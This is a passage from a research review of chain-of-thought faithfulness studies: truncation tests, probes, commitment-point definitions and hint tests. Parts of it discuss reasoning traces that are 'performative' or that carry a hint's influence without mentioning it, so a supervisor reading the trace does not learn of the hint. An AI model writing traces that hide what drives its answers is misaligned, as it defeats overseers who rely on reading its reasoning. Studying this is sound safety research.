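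Turning points are therefore an unreliable sign of real uncertainty. The summary of *Reasoning Theater* says they occur almost exclusively where the probe shows large shifts, but these counts don't support a claim that strong, since a model that is confident throughout still writes one turning point in every 50 steps. The confident traces also probably come from easier questions, where there is less to reconsider.

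The timing is even less clear. The researchers looked for turning points within ten steps of a shift of at least 20% in the probe's leading answer. In R1's MMLU traces, reconsiderations were twice as common after such a shift as elsewhere, but not on GPQA. In gpt-oss-120b, the turning points tended to come before the shift. These patterns changed when the researchers used other windows and thresholds. The timing can be clearer in single traces, such as one for a question about printing in Python 3. The probe moved to 90% for an answer that was right for Python 2, then switched at about the point where the difference between the two versions came up in the trace.

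The probe's confidence can also be used to decide when to stop the model's reasoning. Ending R1's reasoning once that confidence reached 95% saved 68% of the tokens on MMLU and kept 97% of the original accuracy. On GPQA, a threshold of 80% saved half the tokens and again kept 97% of the accuracy. At other settings, the researchers report savings of up to 80% on MMLU and 30% on GPQA with similar accuracy. In these tests the probe itself supplied the answer, so this form of the method works only where the possible answers are known in advance.

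### What a probe may be detecting

A probe can predict an answer correctly without showing that the model has settled on it. The probe may only be detecting the name the model is about to write, since the activations just before a name must contain whatever is needed to produce it. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, separated these two possibilities with puzzles in which the model considers several named candidates. They trained one probe to predict the next candidate mentioned and another to predict the final answer, and tested both just before the model mentioned a wrong candidate.

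In Qwen3.5-4B, the probe for the next mention was right 96.6% of the time, while the probe for the final answer was right 22.1% of the time, compared with 18.6% for guessing. The final-answer probe improved only shortly before the answer appeared. It was at chance sixteen tokens before the model first named the answer in its conclusion, and right 85.7% of the time one token before.

On MMLU, which *Reasoning Theater* also used, Han and colleagues found the opposite pattern. They used the same kind of probe as Boppana and colleagues on a reasoning model, Qwen3-8B. The probe for the final answer beat a simple baseline by 62.8 percentage points, compared with 23.0 for the next mention. It still beat the baseline by 40.2 points where the trace had not yet referred to any option. Han and colleagues could not tell what caused the difference between their two experiments, because the model, the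 task and the probe had all changed. For MMLU, at least, the early answers in *Reasoning Theater* are unlikely to be a side effect of the next word. Its forced answers, which don't rely on a probe, support the same conclusion.

Some decisions seem to form late. *Why2Speak* (2026) describes probes on a model that chooses between actions or abstains. On the same scale from 0.5 to 1, the probes scored between 0.64 and 0.68 for the first three-quarters of the reasoning, hardly better than a classifier that used the text alone. At the end of the reasoning they scored 0.976. A probe at the end may be picking up what the model has just written, so the jump does not show exactly when the choice was made.

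### The last change of answer

Forced answers after every sentence give a record of how a model's answer changes over the whole trace. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, collected such records for several Qwen3 models and gpt-oss-20b. If A₀ is the answer without reasoning and Aᵢ the answer after sentence i, the last change comes just after sentence

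t* = max{ i : Aᵢ ≠ Aᵢ₊₁ }

Everything the model writes after that leaves the forced answer as it is.

On mathematics problems with numeric answers, Qwen3-4B changed its answer about seven times per trace, but it often switched back within three sentences. When Datta and colleagues counted only changes that lasted for several sentences, the average fell to 1.6. By this count, Qwen3-4B changed its answer on 32% of all questions and wrote an average of 760 tokens after the last change.

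| Task (Qwen3-4B) | Questions with a lasting change | Tokens after the last change | Share of the trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 33.0% | 867 | 43.1% |
| Numeric answer | 76.5% | 1,193 | 51.8% |
| Writing a search query | 37.0% | 107 | 44.7% |
| Choosing a tool | 1.2% | 856 | 56.6% |

The 32% figure depends heavily on this mix of tasks. The model almost never changed its choice of tool, so "decide early" is a fair description of those tasks. It describes the numeric problems poorly, because on three-quarters of them the model's first answer differed from its final one.

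Smoothing also makes the unneeded text look longer. On the numeric problems, 847 tokens followed the last change of any kind, and 1,193 followed the last lasting change. The larger number is the better estimate if a brief change near the end of a trace is only noise, but the smaller one is better if such a change means that the model could still have changed its answer.

On numeric problems, raising gpt-oss-20b's effort setting from medium to high increased the text after the last change in its answer from 467 to 1,438 tokens, again with smoothing. Between 32% and 67% of the reasoning still came after the last change on harder benchmarks, which were contest mathematics, GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions.

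Other kinds of question give results in between. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) reports that when models forecast real events, an answer forced without any reasoning matched the model's usual answer on 67% of questions. Reasoning improved the forecasts by 1.9 percentage points. Training also matters. *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (2025) reports that models trained on the outputs of other reasoning models often revise their first answer on less formal questions, while ordinary chat models and reasoning models not trained this way do so less often.

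### The largest jump in confidence

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, looked at how confident the model was in each forced answer. They write pᵢ for the probability of the model's preferred answer after sentence i, and define the commitment boundary as the sentence with the largest increase:

i* = argmax (pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁)

If a model's confidence after each of five successive sentences is 0.30, 0.35, 0.40, 0.92 and 0.94, the boundary is the fourth sentence, where confidence rises by 0.52.

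This definition is useful only if one jump stands out, and in most traces one did. In gpt-oss-20b's solutions to MATH-500 problems, the largest jump was typically 4.6 times the second largest. The boundary's position varied more between models than between tasks. Gemma 4 26B, an open model from Google, often reached it after 13% to 23% of the trace, and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%.

Scalena and colleagues conclude that the model family matters more than the difficulty of the question, whereas Boppana and colleagues stress difficulty. The two groups studied different questions, because Scalena's group removed traces where the model could answer correctly without reasoning or where reasoning added little confidence. The excluded questions are the kind that produced the large gap on MMLU. The differences between R1 and gpt-oss-120b on GPQA suggest that the model matters in *Reasoning Theater*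 too.

Before the boundary, the model often assigned some confidence to other answers. Traces with at least one of these intermediate guesses averaged 688 tokens, compared with 306 for traces that went directly to the final answer. Separate traces for the same problem also tended to contain the same intermediate guesses at similar points. This suggests that the model is actually working on the problem in the text before the boundary.

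To test the text on each side, the researchers raised or lowered some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's solutions to AIME 2025 problems by up to five, then forced an answer.

| Numbers changed | Answer unchanged, errors before the boundary | Answer unchanged, errors after it |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

Errors before the boundary did far more damage than errors after it. The comparison is not quite even, because when the researchers put errors before the boundary, they also removed everything after it, so the model had no later text that might have corrected the errors. When they put errors after the boundary, the model could still use the correct working before it.

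Changing half of the numbers in the later text altered 28% of the answers, so the model did use that text. Scalena and colleagues therefore go too far in calling it "epiphenomenal", meaning that it accompanies the answer without affecting it. As originally written, the later text merely supported the answer that the model already had. The researchers also caution that it may have uses that a forced answer can't reveal, such as adjusting the model's confidence or preparing for a follow-up question.

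Researchers trained a probe to recognize when the model had reached its final answer, and used it to stop the reasoning. On MATH-500, stopping at the first signal saved 39% of the tokens but kept only 89% of the accuracy. Waiting for five signals in a row saved 26% of the tokens and kept 98% of the accuracy. The point where the model reaches its answer is harder to identify while it is still writing than in a finished trace.

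With both this measure and the last change of answer, an experimenter who looks only at the first token can mistake one answer for another, because two different numbers may begin with the same token. Scalena and colleagues found such overlaps in about 9% of cases on average and discarded those traces. Datta and colleagues recorded a single token for each numeric answer, so overlaps may explain some of the apparent early agreement in their results.

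### The first right answer

Parekh and Goyal (2026), in *Drop the Act*, use a simpler definition. Their commitment point is the first step after which the model gives the correct answer when forced:

c = min{ t : F(x, y₁…yₜ) = a* }

F is the forced answer to question x after the first t steps of the trace y, and a* is the correct answer. If the trace has T steps, the share that comes after the commitment point is

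(T − c) / max(T − 1, 1)

If a ten-step trace first yields the right answer after step 4, its score is (10 − 4) / 9, or 0.67. A trace that never yields the right answer scores 0.

The weakness of the definition is that a lucky early guess counts as commitment even if the answer later changes. Consider a multiple-choice question with the correct answer B and these forced answers:

| Cut after step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
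|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced answer | B | C | C | C | D | D | C | B | B | B |

By this definition, the model commits at step 1 and all nine later steps are idle, which gives a score of 1. If we measure from the last change of answer instead, the model settles at step 8, and the same formula gives 2/9, or 0.22. Over steps 2 to 8, the model moved away from the right answer and then returned to it, and step 1 need not have contained a solution.

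Lucky correct answers are common when there are few options and many cuts. A model that guessed at random among four options at each of ten cuts would be right at least once 94% of the time. Real forced answers are not independent guesses, so the actual rate will be lower.

Scoring traces against the correct answer instead of the model's own final answer causes two more problems. A trace that reaches a wrong answer in its first step and contains 50 more steps justifying it scores 0, the same as a trace with no idle steps. Parekh and Goyal acknowledge that a score of 0 doesn't make such a trace faithful. Also, a trace that reaches the right answer but ends on a wrong one still counts as committed.

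These choices matter because Parekh and Goyal use the definition in training. They trained a probe to recognize steps after the commitment point, then withheld the reward from any attempt in which the probe detected too many. On LiveCodeBench programming problems, the share of traces that the probe flagged fell from 26.7% to 7.6%. The final model solved 24 of the 131 test problems (18.3%), compared with 28 (21.4%) after ordinary training. The best accuracy recorded during training, measured with a different sampling method, had risen from 30% to 37%.

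Four problems is few enough that the result could be due to chance, but the definition of the commitment point may also explain it. For programs, a forced answer counted as correct if it passed more than half of the tests. A program that passes six out of ten tests therefore marks the commitment point, and the later steps in which the model finds the remaining bugs count as idle.

### Right answers that last

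Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, avoids lucky hits by requiring the answer to stay right. The commitment point is the earliest cut after which the forced answer is correct at that cut and at every later one:

k* = min{ k : Aⱼ is correct for every j ≥ k }

In the example above, this gives step 8.

Dalton applied the definition to sums of four-digit and six-digit numbers, using three chat versions of Olmo-3-7B from successive stages of its training, all of which write their working in the reply. Each version received partial solutions written by itself and by the other two. Halfway through, at most 18.8% of the solutions in any combination had reached a lasting correct answer. The maximum was 44.4% after 80% of the text, and at the end the share ranged from 40.0% to 84.4% across combinations.

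Many of the same models could give the right answer before doing any reasoning, but their accuracy fell sharply after the first few steps and recovered only near the end. Many of these solutions would count as committed from the very beginning under the first-right-answer definition, but only near the end, or never, under the stricter one.

The model could probably still do the sum when its accuracy fell in the middle. In a separate test on 100 problems, mostly with two-digit numbers, two versions of the model scored 98% and 99% without any working, 17% to 22% when they had to answer after two-thirds of a written solution, and 89% to 96% with the complete working. Dalton suggests that an unfinished solution can make the model more likely to give a partial result, such as the digit for one column. A wrong answer after a cut is therefore weak evidence that the model still needed the missing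 steps, and a definition that requires every later answer to be right may put the commitment point too late.

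## What does it prove if the answer survives truncation?

If a model gives the same answer after its reasoning is cut, it could reach that answer from the question and the remaining text. This doesn't prove that the deleted text played no part in producing the answer in the original run. A changed answer is also ambiguous, because the model may have lost a step it needed or the cut itself may have disrupted its reasoning.

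### Explanations for an unchanged answer

Suppose an experimenter truncates a model's trace for the pens problem and the model still answers 19. The table lists six possible explanations, each with a further test that would help distinguish it from the others.

| What may have happened | Further test | Result if the explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| The model recalled or guessed 19 from the question | Remove the whole trace, then change the numbers in the problem | It answers 19 without a trace but fails on the new numbers |
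| It had settled on 19 earlier in the trace | Apply a probe to the activations just before the cut | The probe finds 19 before the request for an answer |
| It did the missing steps silently when it had to answer | Allow only a number as the answer, and delete more and more steps | It succeeds with a few steps missing and fails with many |
| It wrote the missing steps in its answer | Allow only a number as the answer | It no longer answers 19 |
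| The deleted steps were one of several routes to 19 | Remove the other routes as well | The answer changes only when every route is gone |
| The deleted steps checked the result | Put an error in the earlier text | The model recovers with the checks and fails without them |

An empty trace is the easiest of these tests to add. The early-answering score in *CASE* (2026) starts with an empty trace and then adds one sentence at a time. A right answer without a trace doesn't prove recall, since a strong model can solve a problem this small without writing out the steps. Changing the numbers helps separate recall from calculation, because only a model that calculates will get the new answer right. A probe is less decisive, because if it finds nothing, the answer may be absent or the probe may be too simple to detect it.

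Another way to look for silent work is to give the same truncated trace to a second model, as Zhai and colleagues did with GPT-4o-mini. On MATH-500, Qwen3-30B-Thinking could still answer without the last 90.9% of its steps on average, but GPT-4o-mini could do without only 31.0% of them. For DeepSeek-R1's traces, the figures were much closer, at 69.0% and 58.2%. Zhai and colleagues attribute the gap on Qwen's traces to the model's familiarity with its own writing style. Qwen may also be better at mathematics and do more of the missing work silently. Testing a second model of equal ability from another family would help to distinguish these explanations.

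Checks are the hardest case, because a check that finds no error leaves the answer unchanged. *APR* (2026) reports that a model rarely revises an answer after writing it in full, and the paper treats the verification that follows as nearly worthless. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* tests the objection that such steps are real checks. Across 314 traces, it examines 1,704 steps during which the model's internal answer barely moved. The answer changed in none of these steps, and the paper argues that real checking would sometimes have led to a revision.

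That argument is weaker than it looks because the researchers picked those steps for barely changing the probability of the correct answer, so the answer was very likely to stay the same. A check should also leave a correct answer unchanged. A fairer test would put an error before the check. Zhou and colleagues did something similar by inserting false corrections, and models nearly always recovered if they could continue. In a trace without an error, a truncation test would have classed the same kind of text as having no effect.

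### Explanations for a changed answer

If the model lost a step it needed, restoring that step alone, even in different words, should bring back the answer. If the cut itself caused the problem, moving the cut to the end of a sentence or rewording the request for an answer should be enough.

Truncation itself seems to cause some failures, as when Dalton's models failed after being cut off part-way through sums they could do without any working. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) warn that forcing a model to write for longer may push it outside the conditions of its training. A forced stop could do the same, since an ordinary trace does not end in the middle of a calculation.

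Answers also change by chance. Angdembay and colleagues collected problems that two small models first got wrong and then got right after a hint. When the models tried these problems again without the hint, they solved 59% of them. A single changed answer is therefore poor evidence that an intervention caused the change, at least when the model samples its tokens at random.

A missing answer can also distort the results. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) describes tests with a question about getting to a car wash, where the typical wrong answer was to walk, leaving the car behind. With a limit of 1,024 tokens per run, reasoning seemed to help, and the model committed to the wrong answer in 45% to 95% of runs, depending on the condition. But 35 of the reasoning runs contained no committed answer, and 31 of those had run out of tokens. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, every run finished, the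 wrong-answer rate rose to 85% to 100%, and the apparent benefit disappeared.

### Necessity and sufficiency

A truncation test bears on two properties of a trace that are easy to confuse. Jia and colleagues call a trace C sufficient if it leaves little uncertainty about the answer A:

H(A | C) is low

A trace is sufficient if it fixes the answer, meaning that the entropy H of the answer given the trace is zero. It is necessary if changing it changes the answer. A reader can judge sufficiency from the text alone, but testing necessity takes an experiment because it depends on what the model does with the text.

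A trace can have either property without the other. In the pens problem, a trace that ends with "57 ÷ 3 = 19" is sufficient, but it isn't necessary if the model would answer 19 anyway. A trace that contains only "72" may be necessary for a model that can't do the multiplication silently, but it isn't sufficient, because someone who saw only that number couldn't work out the answer.

If a model gives the same answer after its reasoning is truncated, then under the conditions of the test, the question and the remaining text were enough for that model to reach the answer without the deleted text.

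Jia and colleagues tried to measure necessity by blocking the model's access to its trace while it answered. They recorded how far the probabilities of the possible answers moved:

D_KL( p(A | P, C) ‖ p(A | P) )

The measure is zero if the reasoning trace makes no difference to the answer. One test compared two models on GPQA questions where a hint in the prompt had changed the answer. A panel of four language models judged that Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint's influence in 89.4% of cases and a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model in 54.3%. Although Qwen acknowledged the hint more often, blocking the trace affected its answers less, so the measure ranked it as less dependent on its trace.

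Jia and colleagues conclude that this measure is unreliable on its own. This may be partly because the hint stayed in the prompt when they blocked the trace, so a model could still take the answer from there, however openly it had discussed the hint. Mentioning an influence is different from needing the trace, and there is no reason to expect models to rank in the same order on both.

### Two routes to the same answer

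Suppose a model solves the pens problem twice in one trace:

- Route A: 3 × 24 = 72, 72 − 15 = 57, 57 ÷ 3 = 19
- Route B: one box each makes 24, 15 ÷ 3 = 5, 24 − 5 = 19

Suppose also that this model cannot solve the problem silently, and answers 24 if it has no trace.

| Text left in the trace | Answer |
|---|---|
| A and B | 19 |
| A only | 19 |
| B only | 19 |
| Neither | 24 |

Removing either route changes nothing, and removing both changes the answer. Neither route is necessary, but the model needs one of them.

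Ordinary truncation deletes text from the end, so it never tests route B without route A. It would show that the answer was available by the end of route A, and everything after that would be counted as having no effect on the answer. If the model had written route B first, route A would be counted that way instead. The result depends on the order of writing and doesn't show which route the model used when it had both.

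Deleting one step at a time is even more misleading here. Zhai and colleagues ran this test alongside truncation and called a step critical if deleting it flipped the answer. No step in the example is critical, because deleting any single step leaves one route intact. An experimenter relying on this test would conclude that the model didn't need its trace.

Something similar may explain why the step-removal measure did worse than chance in Angdembay and colleagues' comparison with human labels. For a trace with T steps, it averages the change in the answer's probability when each step is missing:

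(1/T) · Σ | P(a | C) − P(a | C without step i) |

A high score should mean that the answer depends on the written steps. In *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025), the labeled collection that Angdembay and colleagues used, faithful traces with correct answers averaged 0.230, lower than the 0.405 average for traces that justified a correct answer after the fact. The measure's performance at separating faithful from unfaithful traces was 0.349 overall and 0.333 on correct answers, both below the 0.5 expected by chance. On wrong answers it was 0.470, which is indistinguishable from chance.

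Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model that really solved a problem can work out a missing step again, while a justification built around a given answer fails when a step is missing. The labels are somewhat doubtful, because the annotators could probably see whether each answer was right. But the measure also gave results opposite to the expected direction on traces the researchers had labeled by testing whether a hint changed the answer, scoring 0.389 for one model and 0.251 for the other. They caution that the traces without a hint all came from problems the model could already solve, so low scores were expected for those traces.

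### Measures that disagree

*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* compares two measures across 56 combinations of model and benchmark. Both use the logit lens, which converts a model's internal activations into probabilities for words. The early-commitment rate is the share of traces in which the correct answer has passed a probability threshold by the halfway point. The timing match is the share of steps at which either both the internal state and the text have reached the correct answer or neither has.

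The correlation between the two was 0.048, which is practically none. Three imaginary ten-step traces illustrate why:

| Answer reached internally | Answer written | Early commitment | Timing match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 2 | Step 2 | Yes | 100% |
| Step 2 | Step 10 | Yes | 20% |
| Step 9 | Step 10 | No | 90% |

A model that reaches its answer early may also write it down early, in which case the text fairly reflects when the model reached it. The researchers use the early-commitment rate as a stand-in for truncation tests, but they calculated it from activations, without truncating any reasoning. Their result therefore doesn't establish that real truncation tests are unrelated to the timing match.

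Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, give each trace two separate scores. A language model first works out which earlier steps each step logically follows from, and which steps lead to the answer. The researchers then estimate D, the total information that earlier steps give the model for predicting later steps and the answer, and calculate two shares of it:

unfaithfulness = D_beyond / D

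inefficiency = D_off / D

D_beyond is the information that comes from outside a step's logical support. D_off is the information used to produce steps that do not lead to the answer. A model that actually follows a long detour can therefore be both faithful and inefficient.

The scores changed as expected in most of the tests. In one, the researchers gave Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct a private note endorsing its answer and told it not to mention the note. On competition mathematics, unfaithfulness at the answer rose from 3.1% to 5.0%, but unfaithfulness over the whole trace did not rise. An instruction to avoid redundant reasoning cut inefficiency from 35.6% to 17.7%.

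Liu, Zhang and Lei also deleted all the steps that did not lead to the answer and had the models answer again. Accuracy changed by at most half a percentage point in eight of ten combinations of model and dataset. Much of the deleted text would also be classed as idle in a truncation test, but that test would not show whether the model had followed the detour or only written it. Their method also has trouble with redundant routes, because it assigns the answer a single minimal set of supporting steps. In the pens example, it would count one of the two routes as a detour.

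Tests that remove the trace can also disagree with tests that use hints. In a common hint test, the experimenter adds a line such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C". If the model switches to C and its trace doesn't mention the professor, the trace counts as unfaithful. Zaman and Srivastava found that at least 80% of the traces from three small models failed this test. They then replaced the failed traces with three dots. In many settings this changed the answer in more than 20% of cases, and in one setting in 60%, so those answers had depended on traces that had failed the hint test.

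To see how a hint could act through a trace that never names it, Zaman and Srivastava separated two effects on the probability p of the hinted answer:

direct effect = p(hinted question, old trace) − p(original question, old trace)

indirect effect = p(original question, new trace) − p(original question, old trace)

The model wrote the old trace without the hint and the new trace with it. The indirect effect measures how much switching from the old trace to the new one changes the answer once the experimenter has removed the hint. For the professor hint, this effect was statistically distinguishable from zero for all three models on all three sets of questions, so the trace had carried part of the hint's influence without mentioning the hint.

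Zaman and Srivastava call such a trace incomplete rather than unfaithful, which seems right as a description of how the answer came about. But a supervisor who reads the trace still doesn't learn of the hint. Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many traces per question and estimated the chance that at least one would mention the hint. With 16 traces, this chance reached nearly 90% for one model under the professor hint and stayed below 50% for the other two. However, the chance can only rise with more traces. A model that mentions the hint in 13% of its traces would reach 89% after 16 attempts, and a supervisor usually reads only one. For two less conspicuous kinds of hint, extra attempts made little difference in the small models.

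Because so many faithfulness measures conflict, each one needs testing before anyone relies on it. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) proposes counting how often a measure scores a faithful explanation above an unfaithful one. The researchers edit the model's knowledge to create explanations that they know in advance to be faithful or unfaithful.

### Controls for a truncation study

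A sound truncation study needs most of the following controls.

1. Force an answer from an empty trace. Otherwise the experimenter may credit the trace with something the model could do from the question alone.
2. Have the model answer several times from the full trace. If those answers disagree on 10% of questions, a cut that changes 10% has shown nothing.
3. Allow only the final result as the answer, so that the model can't write the missing steps there.
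4. Cut at the end of a step, and try more than one wording of the request. A result that depends on either is probably an effect of the interruption.
5. Count missing answers separately from wrong ones.
6. Keep the traces that ended in wrong answers, and report the match rate as well as accuracy. *APR* describes redundant text after wrong answers too, which a study of correct traces can't detect.
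7. Delete any statement of the answer from the text that remains, because the model could copy it.
8. Record the answer's probability. If it falls from 99% to 55%, the answer stays the same although the model has lost a good deal of support for it. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) scores its tests by this kind of drop.
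9. Include an edit that should do no harm, such as a paraphrase. If the answer changes anyway, the model is reacting to the disturbance.
10. Compare each cut with other cuts in the same trace, since a later cut leaves more text and usually a better answer.
11. Remove steps in groups, and plant errors in front of apparent checks.

Copying is not always a problem. *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?* (2026) found that deleting the sentences that declared an answer hardly lowered accuracy. When the researchers swapped cues in the text to favor a wrong answer, the model followed them only about 6% to 8% of the time. These results come from one setup, but the check is easy to repeat.

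The choice of comparison cut can change a result a lot. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* reports that cutting at a step flagged as idle gave accuracy 7.8 points higher than cutting at a random step of the same trace, but only 2.8 points higher than cutting one or two steps away. Part of this advantage may come from selection, because the researchers chose the flagged step at which the correct answer was most probable. On MATH-500 and GPQA, the flagged cut was no better than neighboring cuts.

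Removing steps in groups takes the most work of these controls. A trace of 20 steps has more than a million possible combinations of deletions, which is too many to test. An experimenter can instead group the steps by derivation and delete whole derivations, separately and together.

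## Which written steps does the answer depend on?

A model's answer depends mostly on what its trace contains about the question, and hardly at all on the trace's length or style. A few sentences in a trace have a large effect on the answer, while most have very little. Researchers disagree about which kinds of sentence matter most, largely because their experiments differ in how they treat the text after the tested sentence.

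### Content, length and style

Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, tested Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters and the two gpt-oss models. The models wrote full traces for the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond and the 12,032 in MMLU-Pro. The researchers cut each trace at every tenth of its length, ended the reasoning there and recorded the probability the model assigned to each option letter, so the model could not continue reasoning in its answer.

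On GPQA, the models scored between 30.8% and 42.3% without a trace and between 49.0% and 73.1% with the full trace. On MMLU-Pro, the scores rose from 40.4–50.4% to 61.1–79.4%. To find out what caused the gains, Ballon and colleagues replaced the traces with three other kinds of text of the same length. The table shows the percentage-point change in accuracy from no trace across the five models.

| Text in the trace | GPQA Diamond | MMLU-Pro |
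|---|---|---|
| The model's own full trace | +18.2 to +30.8 | +18.1 to +33.1 |
| Random tokens | −3.9 to +4.2 | −1.6 to +0.7 |
| A trace for another question | −5.7 to +3.0 | −18.4 to −6.2 |
| The model's own trace, tokens shuffled | +0.3 to +9.3 | +4.7 to +10.8 |

Extra length alone barely changed accuracy, and well-formed reasoning about the wrong question lowered it on MMLU-Pro. Carlon and colleagues found the same pattern when they swapped Qwen3-14B's reasoning traces. Shuffled traces kept some of the benefit, possibly because they still contained the correct number or letter.

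A full trace usually contains the answer near the end, so part of the gain in the top row may come from copying it. The partial traces are better evidence that the reasoning itself helps. Accuracy rose as the model was given more of the trace, most steeply over the last 40%.

Qwen3-8B had the smallest measured gains on both sets, but these are probably underestimates because 27% of its traces contained a command that draws a box around the answer, which then made the model favor option A. On MMLU-Pro, it scored 33.6% after those traces and 71.6% after the others.

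### Faulty traces in a stronger model

Incorrect reasoning can also influence an answer. Ballon and colleagues gave a second, usually stronger model partial traces from which a first model had answered incorrectly. The second model either had to answer immediately or could continue reasoning first. The rescue rate is the share of these cases in which the second model was right, and the anchoring rate is the share in which it repeated the first model's wrong answer.

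The table gives the averages for gpt-oss-120b with faulty traces from gpt-oss-20b, cut at 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of their length.

| | Rescue, answer at once | Rescue, after continuing | Anchoring, answer at once | Anchoring, after continuing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 19.3% | 55.4% | 55.9% | 27.6% |
| MMLU-Pro | 17.7% | 61.1% | 50.9% | 23.9% |

Continuing helped in every pair of models, by 16 to 43 points. The second models could often recover from a faulty trace, but they had to write more text to do so.

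The second model recovered less often from longer faulty traces. On GPQA, the rescue rate after continuing was 43% to 68% when the second model received a fifth of the trace, and 26% to 50% when it received four-fifths. Some of this drop may occur because the questions that the first model still gets wrong after four-fifths of its reasoning are probably harder. The anchoring rate may also include mistakes that the second model would have made anyway. Running the second model on the same questions without the trace would separate these explanations.

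### Why a cut cannot rank single steps

These tests compare long stretches of text. To see why a cut can't isolate one step, let v(k) be the probability of the original answer when the model has the first k of n steps. A cut after step k lowers that probability by

v(n) − v(k) = [v(k+1) − v(k)] + [v(k+2) − v(k+1)] + … + [v(n) − v(n−1)]

The drop in accuracy after deleting several steps measures their combined contribution. A drop of 40 points could come from one step, from ten steps that contribute four points each, or from one step that adds 60 points and another that subtracts 20.

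Cutting the trace after every step and comparing the forced answers doesn't measure the importance of each step either. Suppose a trace for the pens problem starts with a plan to find the total, subtract and then divide, followed by "72" and "57". If the model can do only the division internally, its forced answer becomes right after "57". That step gets all the credit, even though the model might never have reached 57 without the plan and the 72.

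Several groups have therefore changed one step at a time, then deleted the later text, kept it, or had the model write it again.

### Corrupting a step and deleting the rest

In *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026) put an error into one step, such as changing "15 × 2 = 30" to "15 × 2 = 32", and deleted everything after it. They tested three ordinary chat and coding models, Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B and Gemma-2-9B. The tasks were matching brackets, deductions about imaginary creatures (PrOntoQA) and GSM8K, with 100 problems each.

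They measured the correct answer's lead over its closest rival:

L = (score of correct answer − highest score of any other answer) / S

The scores are logits, the raw numbers that a model converts into probabilities. Dividing by S, their typical spread in that model, makes the models comparable. The effect of the corruption is then

100 × (L_clean − L_corrupt) / |L_clean|

A result of 100 means the lead disappeared, and a negative result means it grew. On GSM8K, the averages were 96.7 for Llama, 96.1 for DeepSeek and 61.5 for Gemma. On PrOntoQA, they were 20.6, 84.3 and −52.5. Gemma solved 99% of the PrOntoQA problems, yet favored the correct answer more strongly when its trace was shortened and contained an error. Ye and colleagues take this to mean that Gemma's reasoning distracted it from an answer it already had. Shortening the trace without adding an error might have had the same effect.

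They call the step with the largest average effect the reasoning horizon. They place it at 70% to 85% of the chain and conclude that later text contributes little. Their step counts don't support such a narrow range:

| Task | Steps | Llama | DeepSeek | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 8 | 6 (75%) | 5 (63%) | 6 (75%) |
| Brackets | 12 | 11 (92%) | 11 (92%) | 9 (75%) |
| PrOntoQA | 16 | 16 (100%) | 16 (100%) | 11 (69%) |

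Only three of the nine values fall between 70% and 85%. For two models on PrOntoQA, the effect was largest at the last step, so there was no later text whose influence could fade.

Ye and colleagues acknowledge that deleting the later steps also makes the results ambiguous. If corrupting a step has little effect, the model may not rely on that step, or the earlier steps may already have been enough. The horizon is therefore closer to the point where the model commits to an answer than to a ranking of the steps.

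### Changing numbers in two contexts

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, tried to allow for steps that duplicate earlier ones. They tested eleven models with 1.5 billion to about a trillion parameters, mostly on competition mathematics. They treated each sentence as a step and changed the numbers in it by up to three, or deleted the sentence if it had no numbers. They then forced an answer immediately after it. They did this once with the earlier text intact and once with the numbers in the earlier text changed as well:

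N = P(answer | intact text, step) − P(answer | intact text, altered step)

S = P(answer | altered text, step) − P(answer | altered text, altered step)

True Thinking Score = ½ (|N| + |S|)

Here "answer" means the one the model gives after its full trace. N measures whether the step is needed when the earlier text is sound, and S measures whether the step can lead the model to the answer when the earlier text is wrong. Suppose altering a step lowers the probability of the answer from 0.95 to 0.90 when the earlier text is intact, and from 0.60 to 0.10 when it is altered. Then N is 0.05, S is 0.50 and the score is 0.275. A test that used only the intact text would have found that the answer barely depends on this step.

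Most steps scored close to zero. Zhao and colleagues call steps with very little effect decorative. In a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's AIME traces, the average score was about 0.03, and only 2.3% of steps scored above 0.7. On MATH, a set of competition problems, nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's steps scored 0.005 or less, compared with about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B.

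These shares probably overstate how much of the text is decorative. The experimenters force an answer right after the step, so a step that matters only through later text scores near zero. Early in a hard problem, the model may be unable to reach the answer with or without the step, so the probability of that answer is close to zero either way. This may be why later steps scored higher on average.

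The score is more informative about checks, because the altered context introduces errors before them. In one trace, a model calculated the side of an octagon as 4.14 inches, wrote "Wait", recalculated it more precisely and got 4.14 again. Every sentence of this check scored below 0.005. However, scoring a check sentence by sentence is a strict test, because the check's earlier sentences are part of the altered context.

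Zhao and colleagues also deleted steps in groups, which helps with duplicated steps. Nemotron3-Super-120B kept most of its accuracy on MATH when the researchers removed the lowest-scoring half of its steps, but lost accuracy quickly when they removed the highest-scoring ones. Some of those high-scoring steps may have just stated the answer.

After training on 300 traces pruned in this way, a smaller Nemotron model's average trace on MATH shrank from 732 tokens to 488, and its accuracy stayed at 88%. The paper describes this one-third reduction as 66%, which is roughly the share of the length that remained.

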